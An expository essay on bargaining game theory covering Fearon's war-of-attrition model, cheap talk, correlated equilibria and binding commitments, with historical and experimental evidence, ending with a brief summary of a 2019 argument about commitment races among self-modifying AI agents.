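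A state gains by cheating until the other notices, and from then on it suffers from non-cooperation. The states can therefore enforce a deal if they are patient enough, detect cheating quickly, gain little by it and suffer enough without cooperation. Evenly split deals are easier to enforce than lopsided ones, because a state with a small share has less to lose. Fearon calls a state more powerful if non-cooperation hurts it less. Such a state will not tolerate a very poor deal, so sometimes only deals that favour it are enforceable.

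The war of attrition matters when the states could enforce either of the two deals. If they could enforce only one, they have nothing to bargain over. If they could enforce neither, they have no reason to bargain seriously, because a promise to keep either deal would not be credible.

Suppose state 1 considers holding out for a moment longer. Waiting costs it y + c₁ per year, because it goes without the worse deal and also pays for non-cooperation. If state 2 gives in, state 1 gains x − y in every later year, which is worth (x − y)/r today. Let h₂ be the rate at which state 2 concedes. State 1 is willing to randomise between waiting and conceding only if the expected gain equals the cost:

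$$h_2\cdot\frac{x-y}{r}=y+c_1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h_2=\frac{r(y+c_1)}{x-y}.$$

By the same reasoning, state 1 must concede at the rate

$$h_1=\frac{r(1-x+c_2)}{x-y}.$$

The dispute ends as soon as either state concedes, so the two rates add up, and the expected delay is one divided by their sum:

$$\frac{1}{h_1+h_2}=\frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}.$$

The table shows this calculation for x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and c₁ = c₂ = 0.1. For the detection row, cheating on a cooperating partner yields a payoff of 1.5 a year.

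| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest detection of cheating that still makes both deals enforceable | 3.7 years | 37 years |
| Value today of winning the better deal | 2 | 20 |
| Rate at which each state concedes, per year | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Expected delay | 2 years | 20 years |
| Each state's expected payoff | 4 | 40 |
| Each state's expected payoff if they toss a coin at the start | 5 | 50 |

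Patience makes the treaty easier to enforce because the states can tolerate a delay in detecting violations that is ten times as long. But they also take ten times as long, on average, to reach agreement, because the better deal is worth more to them and another year of waiting matters less.

But the last two rows show that the states lose a fifth of what a coin toss would have given them at either discount rate, so the longer delay is not proportionally more wasteful for them. In general, the war of attrition destroys a share x − y of the total value of immediate agreement, whatever r is. Twenty years of stalemate could still be much worse than two for people who are less patient than their governments.

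State 2's concession rate depends on state 1's costs of non-cooperation. If those costs rise, state 2 gives in sooner, so the weaker state wins more often. This is hard to believe about real diplomacy, but it follows from the assumption that each state knows the other's costs exactly and randomises to keep the other indifferent.

Fearon's second version of the model is more plausible. Each state knows its own cost but only that the other's is between 1 and 2, and the deals are all or nothing (x = 1, y = 0). With r = 0.1, a state whose cost is 2 gives in at once, one whose cost is 1.5 holds out for about 4 years, and one whose cost is 1.1 holds out for about 17. The more powerful state now wins, but both incur costs during the delay that reveals which one it is. With r = 0.01, the delays are again ten times as long.

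### Why not split the difference?

Even the first version has equilibria without delay. If both states expect state 2 never to give in, state 1 does best to concede immediately, and the reverse is also an equilibrium. Patience doesn't remove either of them. Fearon accepts this and predicts costly stand-offs only in some cases where states have a long future together. In his example, with high costs of non-cooperation and a discount rate of 10%, the states agree within a year 63% of the time even in the least efficient equilibrium. But the quick equilibria are not much help to states that have no way to choose between them, because each state wants the one in which the other gives in, as in Battle of the Sexes.

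A more serious objection is that the model allows only two deals. With x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, an obvious compromise is 0.5. Fearon replies that governments are not single actors, and that a leader may need to build a new coalition of ministries and interest groups behind every new offer. He also notes that attrition models have fitted data on labour strikes better than models with smoother bargaining, although employers and unions can usually divide money into small amounts. Still, his result depends heavily on the restriction to two deals.

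Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) shows how much can change without it. Two players divide a sum by making alternating offers. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer a round later, with payoffs discounted by δ. Suppose the player making an offer can secure a share v. The other player could secure v by waiting a round, which is worth δv now, and will therefore accept δv but nothing less. The proposer keeps the rest, so v = 1 − δv, which gives

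$$v=\frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

The players agree in the first round however patient they are, and greater patience makes the division more equal. The first proposer gets about 53% with δ = 0.9 and just over 50% with δ = 0.99. Many divisions are equilibria in the demand game, but here the order of offers and the players' preference for earlier agreement leave only one, provided the players know each other's patience and trust each other to reason the same way.

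Fearon's main answer is that governments rarely know the worst terms the other side would accept. When bargainers have private information, offering compromises may not prevent delay, because a state may have to hold out to prove that it needs better terms. The less a state loses by waiting, the longer it must wait to prove this. In some equilibria of such models, the expected delay grows without limit as the players become more patient.

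In other models, the delay disappears. This result, known as the Coase conjecture, holds under fairly restrictive conditions: one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a mutually beneficial deal exists. Work by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul supports the attrition model when players are unsure of each other's bargaining strategies. But Fearon concedes that bargaining theory does not clearly establish whether a longer future means a longer negotiation.

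### Arms control and trade talks

Studies of negotiations find plenty of argument about terms and little fear of cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign of such fear at the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But if governments negotiate seriously only when they think they can enforce the result, enforcement will look easy in any sample of serious negotiations. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had earlier argued that governments may comply with treaties so well because they promise only as much as they can enforce, and that they may be giving up much more valuable agreements.

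Fearon therefore looked at US–Soviet arms control through the 1950s and 1960s, including the years without serious talks. Inspection was a real obstacle at first, because the Soviet Union expected inspectors to spy and refused to admit them. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that they would spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Serious negotiation began with problems that the two sides could monitor. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could easily detect. Satellites then made it possible to count missiles, and the main disputes in the first SALT talks were about which missiles to count, what the relative limits should be and where each side could put its missile defences.

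But Fearon thinks that inspection was not the main obstacle even in the 1950s. In a 1955 memo, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" of matching American military output, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. This is much like how a player in a war of attrition reasons. Matthew Evangelista, the historian Fearon relies on most for these negotiations, concluded instead that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. If so, no deal at the time would have been acceptable to both sides. Fearon replies that Eisenhower and Dulles did regard the race as costly, and endured it in order to get a better settlement of the wider Cold War. The memo supports him on Dulles, but it is weak evidence of what the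 rest of the government thought.

Trade talks provide stronger evidence of delay. In the last three rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main obstacle was disagreement over who would make the final concessions. The Kennedy Round ended in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to make concessions on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

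Joseph Grieco and Michael Mastanduno explained hard bargaining over trade differently. They argued that a state may refuse a profitable deal because it fears that a partner who gains more will later use the advantage against it. Fearon found little evidence of that fear in their cases. Such a fear would also be a commitment problem, because a believable promise not to exploit the advantage would solve it.

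None of these cases isolates the effect of patience. Fearon could only roughly compare agreements by how long governments expected them to last. Border disputes and civil wars, where a settlement is supposed to be permanent, often last for years, whereas governments quickly agree on joint action to stabilise a currency. The pattern fits the model, but borders and constitutions are also harder to divide, and former enemies in a civil war have good reason to doubt each other's promises.

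Factors other than the expected length of the relationship also affect whether states settle. In talks among many states, a state that holds out risks being excluded, which gives it a reason to settle. For example, when negotiations over the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area without Britain. An established institution can also make failure more embarrassing for whoever causes it, as GATT did, even though its long life makes winning more valuable.

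### Later tests

Researchers have struggled to measure how much governments care about the future. Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009), in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, studied whether states bargain at all. They assumed that two states have a longer shadow of the future if they belong to more of the same international organisations, if their economies are growing faster, and if their governments do not face elections soon. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, welcomed the attempt but doubted that these measures capture only the shadow of the future. Shared membership, for instance, could also make it easier to arrange a meeting.

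The most direct way to test whether a long future delays agreement is to compare treaties with and without an end date. In Fearon's model, states should settle sooner when the gains will last only a few years, because winning better terms is then worth less. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) used a random sample of agreements from several issue areas. Agreements without a fixed duration took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-duration and other short-term agreements.

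This is good evidence for the association, and it supports the model's most surprising prediction. But governments choose whether to include an end date, and Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that they include one more often when they are uncertain how an agreement will turn out. Temporary and permanent treaties therefore probably differ in other ways that affect the speed of negotiation. An end date could also speed up negotiation by letting cautious governments sign a deal they can reconsider, even if nobody was holding out for better terms.

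The results are less favourable for another prediction, that states take longer to agree when their preferred deals are further apart. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990 and inferred each country's opening position from the agreements it had already signed. The distance between these positions affected whether talks began, but not how long they lasted. The countries furthest apart may never have begun talks, which would hide some of the effect on their length. Past treaties are also an imperfect guide to what a government wants from the next one.

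Lechner and Wüthrich also found that democracies concluded trade talks faster, and they attribute this to elections acting as rough deadlines. This fits Fearon's reasoning, because a government that may lose office soon has less time to benefit from better terms. But the advantage disappeared when a treaty required large new commitments. In those cases, voters at home seem to have been the obstacle.

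Laboratory experiments avoid the measurement problem because the experimenter sets the chance of another round. Tingley had pairs of students divide a resource worth 1 in each round. Player A proposed a division, and if player B rejected it, both paid 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning was 30% in the first round and 70% afterwards, so B could expect worse offers later. The game had a 30% chance of continuing after each round for one group of 36 students and a 70% chance for another. In theory, B should accept a generous enough first offer in the short game but reject every first offer in the long one.

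The students moved in that direction once they had experience. In the second half of the sessions, they rejected 51% of first-round offers in the short game and 63% in the long game, a difference that could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.08). The gap was clearer for offers that gave B at least 70% of the resource, of which they rejected 35% in the short game and 61% in the long game. Both pairs of rates are far from the theoretical 0% and 100%. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) reports a similar effect in a separate experiment. Open conflict changed the players' later positions, and subjects chose it more often as the future became more important.

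These experiments show that a longer future can make people less cooperative, but they do not test the war of attrition. In Tingley's game, player B fights because player A cannot commit to remaining generous after becoming stronger. A binding contract would remove B's reason to fight. In Fearon's 1998 model, the states can already enforce either deal, and they hold out because they want different ones.

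## Messages and shared signals before play

Players who cannot sign a binding contract can still tell each other what they intend to do. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and do not directly change anyone's payoff. These messages can still affect payoffs indirectly by changing what players do. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can be useful but do not reliably lead players to an efficient equilibrium.

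A message about the speaker's own plans is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed the message. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

### What a promise is worth in each game

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the promise "I will cooperate" fails both tests. A listener who believes it still does best by defecting. The speaker also does better by defecting, and wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do.

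Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play the Prisoner's Dilemma and let one player in each pair send a written statement of intent. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, and about nine in ten of those who promised then defected. Agranov's review of the experimental literature, *Communication in Games*, reports that people cooperate much more in social dilemmas after talking face to face, but that only announcing an intended action has little or no effect. Farrell and Rabin suspect that many people get some satisfaction from mutual cooperation, and so want to cooperate if the other player does. If so, they are playing a Stag Hunt, whatever the money payoffs are.

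In Battle of the Sexes, "I'm going to Bach" passes both tests. A second player who believes it earns 2 by going to Bach instead of 0 by going to Stravinsky, and the first player then earns 3 by keeping their word. A first player who secretly planned to hear Stravinsky would gain nothing by sending the other to Bach. A believed message therefore selects an equilibrium, though usually the one the speaker prefers.

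In Chicken, a listener who believes the message "I will swerve" does best to go straight, which earns 5 rather than the 3 from swerving. The message "I will go straight" is self-committing, because if the listener believes it and swerves, the speaker does best to go straight. But it isn't self-signalling, because a driver who intends to swerve also wants the other to believe it. A driver who swerves gets 3 if the other swerves too and only 1 otherwise. The listener therefore has good reason to doubt the message unless the speaker can make the threat binding. In an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich that Agranov describes, one-way messages in Chicken raised the share of pairs reaching an equilibrium only from 48% to 53%.

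More coordination in Chicken can make the players worse off. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling model people who reason only a few steps ahead, starting from the guess that others act at random. In versions of Chicken where a crash is very harmful and both players do well if both swerve, many such players swerve when they cannot talk. If one player can announce a plan, they settle on an equilibrium in which only one swerves, and their average payoff can fall.

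### Aumann's argument about the Stag Hunt

The mathematician Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talk may not help even in the Stag Hunt, where it should be most useful because both players prefer the same equilibrium. In his version of the game, the players get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8, because no one else is hunting hares.

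The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing here, because if the partner believes it and hunts stag, the sender gets 9 for stag and only 8 for hare. But a player who has already decided on hare also wants the partner to hunt stag, since that raises their own payoff from 7 to 8. Both kinds of player would therefore send the message, so Aumann concluded that it carries no information about what the sender will do. Without that information, hunting stag is very risky. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 9p for stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) for hare, so stag is better only if p is above 7/8.

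The economist Joseph Farrell had argued in 1988 that this reasoning depends on when the speaker chooses an action. Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker chooses before sending the message. But a speaker who hasn't yet chosen, and who expects to be believed, does best to announce stag and then hunt it. A listener who follows this reasoning can believe the announcement. Each argument is consistent with the beliefs it starts from, so neither is mistaken.

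Charness tested both with payoffs of 90, 80 and 70 instead of Aumann's 9, 8 and 7, and varied what a lone stag hunter received. When one player sent a message and then chose an action, both players hunted stag 86% of the time, compared with 16% when nobody could send one. The rate was 38% when senders had to record their action before writing the message. Two of the six groups in that condition almost always hunted stag, two soon almost always hunted hare, and two remained mixed.

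So messages carried information when the sender sent them before choosing an action, contrary to Aumann's conclusion. The order of decisions shouldn't matter to a player who plans the message and the action together, but it evidently mattered to these students. Charness suggests that choosing the action first may draw attention to the sender's motive for lying.

### One speaker or two

Two sets of experiments by Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross compared one-way and two-way messages. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989), each message stated which action the sender planned to take. Some pairs sent no messages, some had one randomly chosen sender, and in others both players announced their plans simultaneously, either once or three times.

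In the Stag Hunt from Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), *Communication in Coordination Games*, two players who both hunted stag earned 1,000 points each, a player who hunted stag alone earned 0, and a player who hunted hare earned 800 whatever the other did. Subjects played 22 rounds, and the Stag Hunt rates below are for the last 11. The table uses the figures in Crawford (1998), *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*.

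| Messages | Battle of the Sexes: players reached an equilibrium | Stag Hunt: both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | about 0% |
| One-way | 95% | 53% |
| Two-way, one round | 55% | 90% |
| Two-way, three rounds | 63% | – |

(Agranov gives 48% instead of 41% for Battle of the Sexes without messages, which still leaves one-way messages far ahead.)

The players in Battle of the Sexes start in identical positions, and they need something to make them act differently. Letting only one player speak provides this, and the pairs almost always ended up at the speaker's favourite equilibrium. If both players speak, each can announce their own favourite, which leaves them still without an agreement. One-way messages also solve part of the problem for the players. By choosing the speaker at random, the experimenters in effect tossed a coin for the players, who would otherwise have had to agree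 on who should speak.

Farrell's 1987 model of two-way talk shows how much the players can gain without that help. They announce plans simultaneously and carry out the first pair of announcements that forms an equilibrium. If they never produce one, they fall back on the mixed equilibrium. On the Battle of the Sexes payoffs used earlier, that fallback is worth 1.2 to each player. Let s be the probability that a player announces their own favourite. With one round of talk, insisting and giving way must have the same expected payoff:

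$$3(1-s)+1.2s \;=\; 2s+1.2(1-s).$$

This gives s = 9/13, or about 69%, and an expected payoff of about 1.75. With three rounds the payoff is just under 2, and further rounds never take it above 2. A player would get 2 by telling the other to choose, and a coin toss would give an expected 2.5. Extra rounds help less and less because a player with more chances to agree later has less reason to give way now. Crawford finds the experimental results very close to the predictions of Farrell's theory.

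In the Stag Hunt, both players prefer the equilibrium in which they both hunt stag, and each only needs confidence that the other will do so. When both announce that they will hunt stag, each hears the other's intention, whereas a lone speaker must guess whether the listener believed the message.

This explanation is plausible, but later experiments only partly support it. Clark, Kay and Sefton repeated the 1992 game with two-way messages, and both players hunted stag in 70% of cases. When they changed the payoffs so that a hare hunter gained if the partner hunted stag, as in Aumann's game, players still announced stag 81% of the time, but both hunted it in only 19% of cases. In another version, Burton, Loomes and Sefton found two-way messages less effective than one-way ones, with rates of 34% and 52%.

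Charness used the payoffs that had produced the 19% result, but with one-way messages, and both players hunted stag 84% of the time. His experiment also differed in that subjects wrote on paper and came from another university, so the advantage of two-way messages in the Stag Hunt is uncertain. In Battle of the Sexes, the advantage of a single speaker is very large and fits the theory well, but the evidence comes mainly from the 1989 experiment.

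### Coordination in large groups

People often have to coordinate without messages, and this becomes harder in larger groups even if everyone wants the same outcome. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied groups of 14 to 16 people in which each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, but anyone who chose above the lowest paid a penalty. The group is in equilibrium whenever everyone chooses the same number, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. Small groups that stayed together converged on it, but the large groups did not.

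In a Stag Hunt where the stag escapes unless every hunter takes part, a little doubt about each hunter is enough to keep a large group from reaching the best equilibrium. Suppose stag pays 4 if all hunt it and 0 otherwise, hare always pays 3, and a player is 90% sure that each other hunter will choose stag. With one partner, the player should hunt stag, since that requires only 75% confidence. With 14 others who decide independently, the chance that all of them hunt stag is 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, so the player should hunt hare. To choose stag, the player would need to be about 98% sure of each of them. Each player also has to consider that the others have similar doubts.

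Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do, which standard refinements of Nash equilibrium do not capture. According to a review by Camerer and Weber that Ellingsen and Östling quote, communication can fix even this failure, but large groups need a lot of it, because everyone has to send a message and know what the others have sent.

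### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where they would go if they had agreed to meet someone in New York but had forgotten to say where. The most popular answer was Grand Central Station. The station is a focal point because people expect each other to choose it, even though the payoffs are no better there than elsewhere. The committee for the 2005 Nobel Prize, which Schelling shared with Aumann, emphasised his view that almost all decisions involving several people combine conflict with common interest.

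Farrell and Rabin think economists make too much of focal points, because people who need to coordinate can usually talk. In their example, two colleagues want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse diner at the railway station. If the station is the obvious meeting place, they may both go there and get a payoff of 1 each, whereas a short conversation would get them 3 each at a better restaurant. But Farrell and Rabin concede that a rigid convention may work better than talk when the players want different equilibria, because they may lose much of the gain by arguing.

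Symmetry makes an even split focal in the demand game, but it doesn't help players choose a concert in Battle of the Sexes. In Alvin Roth's bargaining experiments, which Crawford reviews, conversation tended to focus expectations on the one or two fairness standards the players had enough shared information to apply. If two standards lead to different divisions, the players still have to choose between them.

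### A traffic light for Chicken

A random signal can give players a distinction they otherwise lack. Aumann's correlated equilibrium describes when they will follow the signal. A device draws a combination of actions at random, with odds that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own action. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what they can infer from their own instruction about the others' instructions and assuming that the others obey.

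In Chicken, a traffic light can show green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green. Green means go straight and red means swerve. Each driver can tell from their own colour which colour the other has seen.

| Signal | Payoff for obeying | Payoff for disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | −5 |

Like the coin toss described earlier, the light gives each driver an average payoff of 3, the same as if both always swerved, and needs no enforcement.

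A light can also show each driver a signal that the other can't see. Suppose both see red 60% of the time, and each is the only one to see green 20% of the time. A driver who sees red thinks there is a 0.6/0.8 = 75% chance that the other has red too. At those odds, swerving and going straight both have an expected payoff of 2.5, so the driver has no reason to disobey. The average payoff is still 3, but both drivers swerve 60% of the time without anyone enforcing it. If both swerving paid 4 each instead of 3, a light with private signals could raise the average to 3.75, while the ordinary light would still give 3. The signals must stay private, because a driver who knew that both had red would go straight.

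Players without a randomizing device can simulate a fair coin toss by talking. Farrell and Rabin describe a method for Battle of the Sexes in which both players say "odd" or "even" at the same time. If they say the same word, they go to one concert, and if they say different words, they go to the other. If one player chooses at random, the other cannot influence the odds. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would often do this, since each player is more likely to argue for the concert they prefer.

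### Agreeing on the signal

A random signal helps only if the players read it the same way. Suppose a lamp stands on each driver's side of the road and exactly one lights up. The first driver thinks a lit lamp means the driver on that side should go straight, and the second thinks it means that driver should swerve. Both then go straight and crash when the first driver's lamp is lit, and both swerve when the second driver's lamp is lit. Their average payoff is (−5 + 3)/2 = −1, much worse than the 2.5 they would get from the mixed equilibrium without lamps.

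Either reading would work if both drivers used it, so they have another selection problem. It is an easy one because, with equal odds, neither reading favours either driver. A law or a short conversation would settle it.

The odds are harder to agree on. If the light gives the first driver green 90% of the time, the drivers' average payoffs are 4.6 and 1.4. Obeying is still the best response to either colour, because the payoffs in the table don't depend on how often each colour appears. Every division of the green time is therefore a correlated equilibrium, but the drivers rank these equilibria in opposite orders, so choosing the odds is another bargaining problem.

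Suppose that without the light the drivers would play the mixed equilibrium, worth an average of 2.5 each. If the light gives the first driver green with probability w, the average payoffs are 1 + 4w for the first driver and 5 − 4w for the second. This narrows the range for w to between 37.5% and 62.5%, where both drivers do at least as well with the light as without it. A driver who would get green less than 37.5% of the time has reason to reject the arrangement, even though obeying the light would be in that driver's interest if both accepted it. Identical drivers will probably see 50% as the obvious choice.

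People seem to judge a signal by the outcome it recommends. Crawford describes an experiment in which Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio publicly suggested an equilibrium to players who could not communicate. When the suggestion was one of three equally good equilibria that treated the players alike, 98% coordinated, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When it was an unfair equilibrium, the rate was 16%. In both cases, all the players could see and understand the suggestion, and following it was an equilibrium.

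Equal odds are a much less obvious choice when the players differ. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, the second player can object to a fair coin, as to taking turns, because both players would get 2 if they always went to Stravinsky. The first player can reply that this gives one side its favourite concert every time.

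## Binding commitments in Chicken and in dividing a sum

A binding commitment removes a player's other options, so the other player no longer has to judge whether to believe it. In Chicken, a driver who has visibly lost the ability to steer can't be bluffing about going straight, as one who only promises to do so might be. In some games, one such commitment is all the players need. But in Chicken and the demand game, the larger share goes to whoever commits first, so each player has a reason to commit before the other.

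### One commitment in each game

In the table, the first player commits, and the second sees the commitment and then chooses.

| Game | First player's commitment | Second player's best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate | defect | 0, 5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate only if the other does | cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Stag Hunt | stag | stag | 4, 4 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Bach | Bach | 3, 2 |
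| Chicken | straight | swerve | 5, 1 |
| Demand game | claim 9 of 10 | claim 1 | 9, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate only lets the other player defect safely. A commitment to cooperate only if the other player does leaves that player a choice between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. To carry it out, the first player must learn what the other has done before acting, or act through a program that can read the other's code. In the Stag Hunt, one visible commitment to hunt stag is enough to get both players to do so, and neither minds who makes it. In Chicken, each driver wants to be the one who commits, because the driver who commits to going straight gets 5 and the one who swerves in response gets 1.

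### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would refuse it. A seller who understands this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

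Negotiators use less artificial versions of the same tactic. Union leaders may stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than they demanded. A government may negotiate under a law that its legislature won't meet in time to change. Schelling thought a convincing commitment usually needs a rationale. Standing firm on an odd figure for its own sake is hard, but it is easier if the figure follows from a principle such as cost-of-living increases.

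The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a binding commitment in Chicken in *On Escalation* (1965), as quoted in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* A skilful player gets into the car drunk, wearing very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window at high speed. Kahn added that the other driver must be watching and must not throw out a wheel at the same time.

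Schelling had already described how the second condition can fail. Suppose everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the bargainers are in the same room, the first to make a firm offer wins. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a commitment before the other's arrives, which binds both to incompatible demands. A bargainer who is known to be out of reach may have an advantage, since news of the other's commitment cannot deter them from making their own.

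A commitment also fails if someone can undo it. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer's bet works only if the third party is hard to reach or refuses to renegotiate.

### Commit or wait

Before playing Chicken, each driver simultaneously either commits by throwing out the steering wheel or waits. If only one commits, the other sees it and swerves. If both commit, they crash. Suppose that if both wait, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average payoff of 3 each.

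| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Commit** | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken, with "wait" in place of "swerve", so the equilibria are the same. The drivers still have to settle who yields, but earlier, and the coin toss that would have settled it fairly no longer protects them.

Without the coin, the result is worse. If drivers who both wait then play the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, waiting together is worth 2.5 instead of 3. In the mixed equilibrium of the new game, each driver commits with probability 5/17 (29%) and has an expected payoff of 2.06. They crash about 12% of the time, compared with 6% if neither could remove the wheel.

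Giving the drivers a still earlier chance to commit lowers the payoff to 1.71, and adding another before that lowers it to 1.46. As the number of chances grows, the payoff falls towards 1, which is what a driver gets by always yielding. These figures assume that the drivers play the mixed equilibrium at every stage. A convention about who commits would avoid the loss, but each driver would want to be the one it favours.

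The same opportunity does no harm in the Stag Hunt. Waiting is never worse than committing to hare, so nobody has a reason to commit to hare. A commitment to stag then guarantees a payoff of 4.

### When commitments can fail

Real commitments are less reliable than throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken, because a player may still be able to back down. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) studies players who make demands without knowing how hard it will be to back down. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) sets out a slightly modified version in which two players announce demands simultaneously. If the demands add up to more than the sum available, each player privately learns whether backing down is free or costs more than the whole sum, then decides whether to stick to the demand or accept what the other offered. Let q be the probability that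 a player faces the high cost and is therefore stuck.

Suppose the players are dividing 10 and q is 20%. If both claim 5, they agree. But suppose one of them claims 6 instead. A player who is free to back down does better to do so in this case, so there are four possibilities:

| Who is stuck | Probability | Payoff to the player who claimed 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, so both back down | 64% | 5.5 |
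| Only the player who claimed 6 | 16% | 6 |
| Only the player who claimed 5 | 16% | 5 |
| Both | 4% | 0 |

If both back down, each gets the other's offer and half of what remains. The average is 5.28, so claiming 6 beats claiming 5, because a player who can probably back down risks little by asking for more. If q were 60%, the average would be only 3.52, because both players would be stuck 36% of the time.

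Dutta shows that if q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. Stronger commitments don't guarantee agreement either. For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players make incompatible demands and lose the whole sum with probability q², which is 81% when q is 90%.

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) assumed instead that each attempt at commitment has a small cost and succeeds with a fixed probability q, however large the demand. If q is below 1, repeatedly ruling out strategies that are worse whatever the other player does leaves only one outcome, in which both players try to commit to the whole sum and end in conflict with probability q².

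To see why, suppose for simplicity that q is 60%, the small cost is zero, and two uncommitted players split the 10 evenly. If only one player succeeds in committing, that player gets almost all of the 10.

| | Other waits | Other attempts to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Attempt to commit** | 8, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player does better by attempting to commit, whatever the other player does, but both would gain if neither could commit. A smaller demand wouldn't help a player whose rival claims everything. If the rival's commitment succeeds, the player gets nothing whatever they demand, and if it fails, the player gets more by demanding more.

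If commitments never fail, the game is like Chicken again. A player who knows the other will commit does better to wait and save the cost of committing. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three outcomes. In two, one player gets the whole sum, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. In the simplified version, with a commitment cost of 0.1, each player attempts to commit 98% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and they end in conflict 96% of the time. An earlier version of their work, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), concluded that the only workable alternative to costly conflict is for one side to have much more authority than the other, which would settle who yields, though not fairly.

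These results depend heavily on how commitments fail. Dutta points out that a very large demand leaves the other side little reason to concede. This effect restrains demands when the cost of backing down can take any value over a range and both players learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. If both face the same uncertain cost, disagreement disappears. With more than two players, the outcome also depends on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, an inefficient equilibrium always exists if a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule.

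People are also less aggressive than the models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit in advance, theory predicted a demand for €10, but responders committed to about half or a little more. When both could commit simultaneously, both chose about half, and by the later rounds they wasted almost none of the money. Any two commitments that added up to €12 and left the proposer at least €2 would have been an equilibrium, so the even split was probably a focal point. The experiment is weaker evidence about bargainers without an obvious division to aim for.

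### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applied this reasoning to advanced AI systems that can alter their own code. He considered agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. They give in to a credible commitment if resisting would leave them worse off, and make such commitments themselves if others will give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

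"Before" here refers to what an agent knows, not necessarily to clock time. An agent that studies its rival, by reading its code or simulating it, may discover a commitment that it then does best to accept. A rival that can predict this has a reason to make the commitment. Thinking longer can therefore leave an agent with a worse share of the gains, even though everyone would benefit if they all thought longer before committing.

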